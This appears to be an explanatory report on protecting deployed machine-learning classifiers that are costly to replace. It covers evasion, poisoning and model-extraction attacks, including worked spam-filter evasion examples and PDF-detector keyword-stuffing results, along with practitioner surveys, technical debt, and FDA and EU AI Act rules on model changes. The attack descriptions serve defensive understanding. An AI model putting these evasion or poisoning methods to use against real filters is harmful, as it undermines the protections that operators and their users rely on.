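# Securing deployed classifiers that are costly to replace

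## What is a legacy classifier, and how can it be attacked?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Spam filters, malware detectors, fraud models and face matchers are all classifiers. Most are now built with machine learning, in which engineers collect examples whose categories they already know and an algorithm derives a sorting rule from them. Many of these systems face people who want them to fail. Replacing a classifier with a better one would help, but for many organisations this is slow or expensive.

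A legacy classifier is a deployed classifier whose owner cannot change its learning algorithm or trained model without high cost, long delay or new approval. Even a model deployed last month is a legacy classifier if getting a change approved takes a year.

### How a learned filter works

Take a spam filter that uses a support vector machine (SVM), a standard learning algorithm in security products. The algorithm needs numbers, so the designers choose features, which are measurements of each message. A real filter has thousands. This one has two: x₁ counts sales words such as "cheap", and x₂ counts words typical of office mail, such as "meeting". Each training message also carries a label, spam (+1) or legitimate (−1). Training means finding weights w and an offset b so that the score

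g(x) = w·x + b

comes out positive for spam and negative for legitimate mail. Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −3, so that g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3. A message with four sales words and one office word scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the filter blocks it. The line where the score is exactly zero is the decision boundary. Messages on the line or on its spam side go to the spam folder and the others go to the inbox.

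An SVM separates the two kinds of training message with the line that has the widest gap, or margin, between itself and the nearest examples. Real mail rarely separates cleanly, so the usual version allows some messages to violate the margin. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the training problem as minimising ½‖w‖² + C Σξᵢ, where ξᵢ measures how far message i violates the margin and C sets how heavily violations are penalised. Only messages on or inside the margin influence the boundary, a property that matters for security. The rest could be removed from the training set without moving the boundary.

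Once the filter is deployed, the mail it receives changes, partly because of the filter. Spammers notice that "cheap" gets them blocked and write "che4p" instead. The operator retrains on the new spam, "che4p" becomes a spam word, and the spammers try something else. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, periodic retraining, in which incoming data accumulate in a buffer and the system trains a new classifier from the buffer after a fixed interval or when performance drops below a threshold.

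*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave this cycle an early formal treatment. It was motivated by how quickly deployed classifiers degrade once opponents adapt, and by the effort and money people spend repeatedly repairing them by hand. The paper models the contest as a game in which every edit has a cost to the spammer, who makes the edits only if getting through is worth more than they cost. For example, a spammer gains nothing by editing a sales pitch so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The paper proposes a classifier that anticipates the spammer's lowest-cost edits, and in its spam experiments this classifier did much better than an ordinary one. However, using it means replacing the deployed classifier, which the owner of a legacy system may be unable to do.

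### What the owner can still change

Owners get stuck in different ways, and the way they are stuck decides which protections they have left.

Some owners can retrain their classifier as often as they like, but only with the same learning algorithm. Their classifier is a fixed learner. The SVM spam filter is one if the SVM is built into the product and the operator can only feed it new mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that Gmail's spam filter and the malware classifier of the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal both updated continuously on newly received samples, and that attackers sent them misleading ones. Google can presumably change its own algorithm, but a company that buys a filter from a vendor usually can't. The owner of a fixed learner has the most options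 for defence, since it can filter, rewrite or add to the training data as well as treat the inputs. It is also the most exposed, because strangers supply part of that training data.

A frozen model no longer learns. Software that reads medical scans is a typical case, because a regulator approves one particular version and a retrained version may need a fresh review. The owner can no longer defend the model by changing its training data. Attackers cannot poison it with new training data either, though any poison in the original data still affects it. The owner still runs the model, and so can clean or reject inputs before they reach it, inspect its scores, change the threshold for raising an alarm, and limit how often anyone may query it.

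Other organisations never hold the model. A vendor trains it, hosts it and returns an answer, as cloud providers do with the models they rent out. Several US state workforce agencies, for example, relied on the face recognition service ID.me to verify people's identities. Such an agency controls the process around the model, including who may submit a claim, which cases go to a human and what second proof of identity to ask for. It cannot retrain the face matcher, and it may not know when the vendor has retrained it.

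### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The standard classification of attacks comes from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) and has three axes. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it only exploits the finished classifier. It violates integrity if it gets harmful inputs accepted, and availability if it gets harmless ones blocked. It is targeted if it aims at one particular input and indiscriminate if it aims at a broad class of inputs. The axes are independent, so there are eight types of attack.

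In one of their spam examples, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so if it retrains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it may let the real campaign through. This is a causative attack on integrity. In another example, a causative attack on availability, an attacker packs ordinary office words into obvious spam so that the retrained filter starts to block office mail.

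Most current writing uses plainer names. A poisoning attack inserts or alters training data so that the next trained model errs as the attacker wants. An evasion attack leaves training alone and alters an input at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is an adversarial example. In the form that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, an input x′ is an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x with label y if

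f(x′) ≠ y, d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and x′ is a valid input,

where f(x) is the category the classifier assigns, d is some measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the limit on how much the attacker may change.

The blocked message from earlier has four sales words, one office word and a score of 4. Let d be the number of words changed and let ε be 3. Changing one "cheap" to "che4p" lowers x₁ by one and the score by two. Two misspellings bring the score to 0, which still counts as spam. Three give x′ = (1, 1) and a score of 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the message reaches the inbox.

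If the spammer can only add words, evasion takes five added office words, because each lowers the score by only one. The result is x′ = (4, 6), with a score of −1. Five additions exceed the limit of ε = 3, so this spammer has no adversarial example. A claim that a classifier resists evasion therefore means very little without a stated distance, limit and list of permitted changes.

The operator could also respond by moving the threshold, for example by blocking everything that scores −2 or more. That would catch both altered messages but also send more legitimate mail to the spam folder. This fix is easy to make, even for a frozen model, but a sensible attacker expects it and pushes the score well past the threshold.

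Attackers can evade real detectors almost as easily as the toy one. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work that dates back to 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and allowed the attacker only to add keywords, since removing them tends to break the file. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords got past the linear SVM almost every time. This works because, as the formula for g shows, the gradient of a linear score (the direction in which it changes fastest) is w at every point. The attacker can therefore keep adding the most useful keyword until it reaches its cap, then move on to the next.

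Neural networks appeared much more robust in the same experiment, partly because the attack followed the slope of their score, which was nearly flat over large regions. When the researchers added a term to the attack that made each malicious file more like known harmless ones, many more evaded detection.

### What the attacker knows

These results depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the features and the type of algorithm but not the learned weights.

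White-box tests assume that the attacker has a copy of the model's weights, which few spammers do. The PDF experiment suggests that this assumption makes less difference than one might expect. It also tested a grey-box attacker, who knew the features and the algorithm but not the trained model. This attacker collected 100 files, labelled them with the target detector's own verdicts and trained a substitute model on them. Attacks designed on the substitute evaded the real detector only slightly less often than white-box attacks did. For black-box attacks, which rely on queries alone, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

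Building such a copy is a form of model extraction, an attack that uses queries to recover information about a model's structure or parameters. A rough copy is enough for an evader if the real model makes similar mistakes, so the attack can work even though, according to the same taxonomy, exact extraction is impossible and recovering a functionally equivalent model is computationally intractable in general. This matters most for models behind a vendor's interface, where secrecy can seem like a sufficient defence.

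Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to get data into the training set, but an SVM is an attractive target because it depends on a few examples near the margin. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how adding a malicious point shifts the trained boundary, then moved that point step by step in whatever direction raised the error most. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single such point raised the error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to between 15% and 20%. The attack assumed full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data, so it is close to a worst case. Still, a fixed learner is exposed to poisoning each time it is retrained, so some owners try to filter the buffer first.

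### How researchers measure resistance

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within the limit ε. If a filter classifies 95 of 100 test messages correctly and an attacker can cause it to misclassify 60 of those 95, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, this count overestimates the model's robustness.

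The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original input, computes which small change would most increase the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its output is), takes a step that way and, if the result has strayed beyond ε, pulls it back to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats. With a separate limit of ε on each feature, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

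where L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, α is the step size and Π does the pulling back. On the two-word filter the direction never changes and one big step would do. On a neural network it changes from point to point, which is why the attack needs many.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a classifier's security. Croce and Hein studied an image classifier on which PGD failed because the scale of the scores made the gradients zero almost everywhere. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, gave a much more accurate measure of its weakness. Flat scores created the same illusion of security in the PDF detectors.

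AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an existing gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only queries. In tests on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it produced lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench used it to rank more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

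A fixed suite is limited because it takes no account of the particular defence it is testing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. For example, if the defence cleans each input before the model receives it, an adaptive attacker takes the cleaning step into account while searching for a harmful change.

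Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen defences from leading conferences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and got around all of them. Almost all of these defences had already passed adaptive tests by their own inventors. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. A protective layer for a legacy classifier therefore has to be tested against attackers who know it is there, since a layer that stops earlier attacks may do nothing against such attackers.

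Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. The idea is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers,

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the worst permitted change δ to each input, in practice with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the model to do well even then. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best MNIST model kept an accuracy of more than 89%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%, which was a record at the time and still meant that the attacker won more often than not.

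The method takes computing time and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. The more basic obstacle for the owner of a legacy classifier is that the method changes the training procedure and produces a new model. The owner can't use it if the model is frozen, or if the learner can be retrained on new data but its training procedure can't be changed.

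## Why do organisations keep classifiers that are open to attack?

An organisation may keep a vulnerable classifier because nobody there knows about the weakness, because the people who know cannot fix it, or because they have weighed the risk and accepted it. These cases look alike from outside but need different remedies. An owner who has never heard of evasion attacks needs to have the classifier tested against them. If a vendor controls the model, the owner needs protection around it or a different contract. An owner with good reason to think that nobody will attack may not need to change anything.

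Several research groups have asked practitioners about this directly. Their samples are small, and their studies provide more evidence about ignorance than about the other two reasons.

### What practitioners know about the attacks

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They spoke to whoever built the models and whoever handled security at each one. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The introduction gives this as 25 of 28, but the results section and table both have 22 of 25.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic"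 and was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware.

Most of these organisations worked in fields where security matters, such as cybersecurity, health care, banking and government, so companies with less reason to worry about security were probably no better prepared. Popular machine learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, will train a vulnerable model as readily as a robust one, but many of the security analysts assumed these libraries were already hardened against attack, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company.

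For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees about how they picture the threat. They had participants draw their systems and mark where attacks could happen. Participants often confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One said that an attacker attempting evasion would need to know which keys the company used. But evasion doesn't require a break-in. A spammer who writes "che4p" to get past a filter only has to send an email, so better protection for the company's passwords wouldn't stop the attack.

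Some participants had protection without knowing it. Three had people checking the system's output, and others retrained their models regularly, for reasons unrelated to security. Both practices can make an attack harder, so a practitioner's ignorance doesn't prove that the system is defenceless. However, a company that doesn't know a manual check is protecting it may drop the check to save money.

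### Barriers inside companies

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied why companies leave known defences unused. They recruited data scientists and data engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork and obtained 21 valid interviews. The job advert did not mention security, so it did not particularly attract people who cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence. Mink and colleagues sorted the obstacles into three groups: learning about the attacks, assessing the risk and putting defences in place.

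Participants mostly learned what their projects, employers or degrees required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Anyone curious could turn to research papers, which several participants found hard to follow or apply, or to podcasts and blogs, which described attacks but rarely explained what to do about them. Several participants regarded security as a separate field. The main exception was a data scientist in defence intelligence who dealt with hostile behaviour all the time, but whose team still had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real.

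Risk assessment was weak for a related reason. Participants tested their models thoroughly for accuracy, and some also tried odd inputs. One offered a treat to colleagues who could break the model with an input of their choice. But trying strange values by hand is unlikely to reveal the small, calculated changes that an attack such as PGD finds. Only one participant had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release, and none monitored a deployed model for them. A few watched for falling accuracy or shifts in the data, which might reveal a crude poisoning attack. Successful evasion is harder to notice this way because the input usually looks harmless.

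Some participants had considered the risk but misjudged it. One, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that attackers would have to get into the company's internal systems before they could craft adversarial examples, but black-box attacks need only the public interface. Another, at a bank whose clients could query its models, relied on the general security team as the first line of defence. That team might well stop an intruder, but a client could attack the models using only permitted queries.

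The remaining obstacles were organisational. Data, modelling and security teams worked separately, and often nobody was responsible for protecting the model. One participant said this was the security programmer's job, and another thought the security or IT staff were already doing it. Projects also had little spare time. The participant from defence intelligence estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

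Another obstacle was that some defences reduce accuracy. One participant said that a bank would not accept this, because less accurate predictions cost it money. Another thought that customers would accept it if an attack could otherwise make the project fail. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely and how damaging an attack would be, which almost nobody in the study had tried to find out.

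None of the participants knew of any ready-made defensive tools, although free ones existed. Many said they would look for a defence in the libraries or cloud services they already used. So some organisations that say they lack the right tools, as most did in Kumar and colleagues' study, may not know what is available. Others may have found that the available tools don't fit. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) considers this objection to its own argument, acknowledging that companies may already have enough defences to choose from but find them slow, expensive or hard to build into a working system.

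The Upwork interviews apply only in part to the classifiers discussed here. The participants forecast sales, valued property, summarised documents and transcribed calls. None gave spam filtering, malware detection or fraud detection as their field. Skipping an attack test may be sensible for a sales forecast that uses only internal data.

Teams that face attackers every day probably know more about attacks. In the study by Bieringer and colleagues, one participant from a cybersecurity company had designed the system with standard attacks in mind and relied on monitoring to catch the rest. But another participant in cybersecurity could not yet imagine how evasion would work in real life.

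### Deciding to live with the risk

Some practitioners know about an attack but conclude that it does not matter to them. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and let them explain in their own words why they considered an attack relevant or not. Those who dismissed evasion mostly wrote that an attacker could not reach the necessary data (11 answers), that the attack made no sense for their application (10) or that nobody would bother (7). For poisoning, the most common reason was again that outsiders had no access to the data.

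Many of these reasons are good. One respondent's training data came from the company's own clinical studies, which outsiders would find hard to tamper with. But five of the people who dismissed evasion seem to have confused it with a different attack, since they defended the quality of their training data, which evasion does not affect.

Experience gave respondents little reason to worry. About 17% had seen someone get around one of their AI systems, but only five described an incident that the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. In two of those incidents, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. These numbers may be too low, because the Upwork interviews suggest that few companies monitor for attacks, so some may have missed them.

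The survey also gives some evidence that organisations respond to perceived risk. Those that had experienced or expected an incident had more protective measures in place, as did those further along in deploying models. Company size made no detectable difference. However, the list of measures included documentation and incident response plans, so an organisation could have several in place and still run a classifier that an attacker could defeat by adding five keywords.

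How often is it true that attackers lack access? Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put questions about access to 271 practitioners:

| Situation described | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders cannot reach the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders cannot send the model inputs | 48.1% |
| Access is sufficient for black-box evasion | 34.6% |
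| Access is sufficient for white-box evasion | 4.1% |

The rows overlap, and some respondents skipped questions. On these figures, lack of access is a fair reason to dismiss evasion for about half of the systems, but a bad one for at least a third. About 16% of respondents don't limit the number of queries, so an attacker can try as often as they like.

Respondents who knew about AI security restricted access no more than the others did. They may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or they may have had no say because customers need to query the product for it to be useful. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct, and interviews generally have the same limitation in establishing motives.

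Ignorance is the easiest of the three reasons to establish. Someone who thinks evasion requires a stolen password is mistaken, whatever else they say about their job. But one employee's ignorance does not show that the whole company is ignorant, because a data scientist who has never met the security team cannot say what that team knows. Kumar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by speaking to both data scientists and security staff.

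It is harder to show that a company was unable to act. A company that says "We have no time" usually means that it chose to spend the time on something else, and the interviewers had no way to check whether it could have chosen differently.

It is even harder to establish from interviews that an organisation made a reasoned decision to accept the risk, because people who are asked why an attack is irrelevant can think of a reason on the spot. A written risk assessment from before the interview, with an estimate of the likely losses and the name of whoever accepted them, would be better evidence, but none of these studies reports one. Leaving a model unhardened can be rational when attacks are rare and protection is expensive, but the interviews cannot show how many owners compared the likely losses with the cost of protection.

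Self-reports have other weaknesses. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. Two multinational companies declined to take part in Bieringer and colleagues' study after internal risk assessments, so the sample may be missing some of the most cautious firms.

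### Technical debt and lock-in

Even a well-informed owner with money to spend may find a classifier hard to replace, partly because of technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A shortcut gets a product finished sooner, but the team then has extra work whenever the product has to change, which is the interest on the debt. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning systems are especially prone to such debt. Much of it is in the data and in the connections between systems, where a code review won't find it.

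One source of debt is that the parts of a model depend on each other, which Sculley and colleagues summed up as "changing anything changes everything". If the operator of the two-word spam filter adds a third feature, the number of links in a message, retraining can also change the weights on sales words and office words. The filter may then treat even messages without links differently than before.

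The code around an ordinary classifier can also turn it into a fixed learner. A learning algorithm from a general-purpose package needs a lot of code to feed data in and pass results on. Sculley and colleagues estimated that this "glue code" could make up 95% or more of a mature system. Because it is written for one package, even trying out a different algorithm can become too expensive.

Other systems also come to depend on the model's exact output. Suppose the mail server sends every message that scores 0 or more to the spam folder, and someone later adds a rule to delete those that score above 5. The company then buys a better filter, which reports the probability of spam as a number between 0 and 1. Every score is now at least 0 and none exceeds 5, so the server sends all mail to the spam folder and deletes nothing.

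Anyone who knows about both rules can fix them in minutes. But Sculley and colleagues warned about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owner knowing. When a model has such consumers, nobody has a full list of what to fix.

Sometimes another model depends on the classifier's output. Six of the 15 practitioners whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed described projects with several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and one said that the models ran one after another. A later model may have learned to correct the earlier one's typical mistakes. If the owner then improves the earlier model, the later one still corrects for mistakes that no longer occur, which can make the overall result worse.

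Many organisations also depend on vendors for their models. Ten of the 28 organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on their own data. Only about a quarter used no third-party models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can inherit its weaknesses without seeing the original training data. A company that rents a finished classifier has even less control. To replace it, the company must connect a new service, reset every threshold that relied on the old scores and, in some fields, get the new system approved.

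An organisation may also keep an old classifier because the data used to train it and the people who built it are gone. To train a new fraud model, for example, a company needs past transactions that investigators have labelled as fraudulent or honest. It may have deleted these records, or the vendor may hold them. Using the old model to label new transactions takes less work than having investigators do it, but the replacement then learns the old model's mistakes, possibly including the ones that attackers exploit.

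When staff leave, the organisation loses their knowledge of why particular features and thresholds were chosen. Often no one person knew the whole system to begin with. In the Upwork interviews, some data scientists did not know how their data had reached them, and one data engineer knew little about what the modellers did with the data.

A company that manages to change its model has to show that the change worked. Kumar and colleagues found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model, or for checking that the patched version performs as well as the old one without sharing its weakness. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, so a replacement may not be safer, and it may misclassify some inputs that the old model handled correctly.

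There is little evidence on how often lock-in keeps a vulnerable classifier in service. Technical debt came up in only two of the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, fewer than 6% of respondents worked for organisations that had run models in production for more than five years, so most of these systems had had little time to accumulate debt. None of the studies reports how many owners tried to replace a vulnerable model and gave up.

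### Has the picture changed?

The share of organisations with a process for checking the security of AI before they use it rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), and 40% now repeat the review periodically. AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the survey covered 804 executives, academics and public-sector security leaders in 92 countries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, cites the older 37% figure as evidence that security is falling further behind adoption, but the newer survey suggests the opposite, at least on this measure.

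The improvement may not have reached legacy classifiers. The survey question covered AI tools in general, and respondents' most common worry about generative AI was that it would leak data. A company that vets the chatbots its staff use could truthfully report a review process, even if it has never tested its own fraud model against attacks. A review before deployment also does not protect a model that was deployed years ago.

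Figures for ordinary businesses are lower. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures for its risks. That 31% includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet, so the share with security measures may be higher among businesses already using it.

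Newer studies of practitioners add little on this point. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Respondents with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks. A background in machine learning was not linked to greater concern, but a real link could easily go undetected with only 12 people.

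Many practitioners also still trust the platforms that host models. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with built-in security scanners, such as Hugging Face. These scanners can catch malicious code hidden in a model file, but they do not test whether the model is easy to fool.

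## How do approval and security rules affect the decision to change a model?

Approval rules slow changes to a model because a regulator that has examined one version may want to examine the next. Security rules encourage changes because makers are expected to fix weaknesses in their products. An owner subject to both needs to know which fixes count as routine updates and which count as a new product.

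Take a hypothetical company whose software looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared it in 2021, and European hospitals use it too. A researcher now shows that tiny changes to an image can hide a collapsed lung from the model. The company considers three fixes:

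- A signature check would confirm that nobody has altered the file since it left the scanner, and would leave any file that fails in the radiologist's ordinary queue.
- A smoothing filter would slightly blur every image before the model sees it, to wash out small malicious changes.
- Retraining would use adversarial training to produce a new model.

### When the FDA wants to see a device again

Most medical software reaches the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. FDA regulations require a new 510(k) before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and before any major change in what the device is for. The maker decides whether a change requires a new submission and keeps a written justification if it decides not to file, though FDA inspectors may later disagree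 with that decision.

The agency's 2017 guidance on software changes is more lenient about security fixes. The maker usually doesn't need to file for a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity, provided it has no other effect on the device.

The signature check probably qualifies, because the model gives the same answer as before on every file that passes. The company would still have to test it, because if the check rejected one legitimate file in ten, some patients with collapsed lungs would wait longer than they do now.

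The smoothing filter also doesn't change the model, but it changes every patient's image. The main sign of a collapsed lung on an X-ray is a thin line at the lung's edge, and blurring can remove that sort of detail. The company could hardly argue that the filter affects only security, so the company would probably need a new 510(k). Retraining would almost certainly require one, since a new model will give different answers on some ordinary images. Putting a fix outside the model doesn't avoid review if the fix changes what the device tells doctors about ordinary patients.

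### Getting changes approved in advance

A maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the marketing application, and the maker can then carry them out without filing again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It covers the 510(k) route and the two routes for newer or riskier devices, and explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

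A plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The X-ray company's plan might allow it to retrain the model every year on new images from the same types of scanner, and to release the new version if it finds at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one.

Such a plan suits routine retraining better than defence against attacks. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, so it might produce a model that falls below the plan's 92% floor. It is also a different training procedure, which the company would have had to describe in the plan. A maker that expects attacks can include it from the start. The X-ray company has no plan because the FDA cleared its software before these plans were in common use. To get one, it would have to make the kind of submission it hoped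 to avoid. If it has to file anyway, it could submit the retrained model and a plan for later retraining together.

A new submission also subjects the device to newer security law. Since March 2023, anyone who submits an internet-capable device to the FDA has had to include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and be able to supply patches. Devices the FDA cleared earlier are exempt until a change requires a new submission. So the X-ray company could avoid these requirements for years by leaving the weak model unchanged, although the FDA's general rules on device quality and on correcting dangerous faults would still apply.

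### Devices that nobody can reasonably protect

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defines a legacy device as one that cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats. Age alone doesn't decide this, so even a newer device can qualify (IMDRF, 2023). Under this definition, a device that contains a frozen model is not a legacy device if a signature check and other outside controls protect it well enough.

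Industrial Cyber's *IMDRF guidance covers principles and practices for cybersecurity of legacy medical devices* says the guidance spreads responsibility over the life of a device, with security risks considered at every stage from development to the end of support. FDAnews' *Legacy Devicemakers Must Still Support Cybersecurity, IMDRF Says* reported that the 2022 draft advised makers to tell customers before purchase when security support would stop. A hospital that knows the date can budget for a replacement. Otherwise, the forum warns, legacy devices can stay in use indefinitely where an organisation lacks the staff and money to manage them. The guidance isn't law, and individual regulators decide how much of it to enforce.

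### The EU exemption for systems already on the market

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that need an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I, such as many medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples.

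Many of the classifiers that attackers target most are not high-risk under the act. Spam filters and malware detectors are not normally on either list. Annex III also excludes financial fraud detectors and face matchers that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A face matcher that identifies people in a crowd is high-risk, and so is the X-ray software.

In May 2026, EU negotiators rejected a proposal to exempt medical devices from most of the act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that a separate revision of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could still have a similar effect.

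Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date comes under the act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Lawmakers then agreed to postpone the duties, and for a while it was unclear whether the cut-off would move too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, gave the new dates for the duties but kept the old cut-off. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* concluded that systems launched between the old date and the new ones would get no exemption.

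The final text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July and in force since 27 July, superseded that reading. It ties the cut-off to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply. That date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. For AI in Annex I products, the natural reading is 2 August 2028, although the article refers to a single "date of application" and the act now has two.

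The exemption covers a whole type and model. If the X-ray company lawfully sells one copy before August 2028, it can keep selling identical copies after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

### Which fixes end the exemption?

A recital to the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current definition of that term in Article 3(23). A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

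The definition allows for planned changes, much as the FDA's plans do. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a system may keep learning after its release if the maker has set out the changes in advance and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This is a problem for exempt systems, which may never have had a conformity assessment under the AI Act. An exempt hiring tool, for example, has no earlier assessment in which its maker could have foreseen a change. The X-ray software has been assessed under device law, but the text doesn't make clear whether that assessment would count.

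It is also unclear whether changing a filter counts as a substantial modification. CERRE proposes that regulators list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, and its own list includes reconfigured input filters and new safety thresholds as well as retraining. A change could therefore count even if the model stays the same. However, the act's concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product rules. Under the Commission's guide to those rules, a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, while a software update that doesn't affect compliance can count as maintenance.

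On that approach, the signature check looks like maintenance. Retraining probably counts as a substantial modification, because it changes the model's accuracy and robustness, both of which the act regulates. The smoothing filter could count as either maintenance or a substantial modification, depending on whether tests show that it makes the software miss more collapsed lungs. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and until it publishes them the company would need legal advice on the filter.

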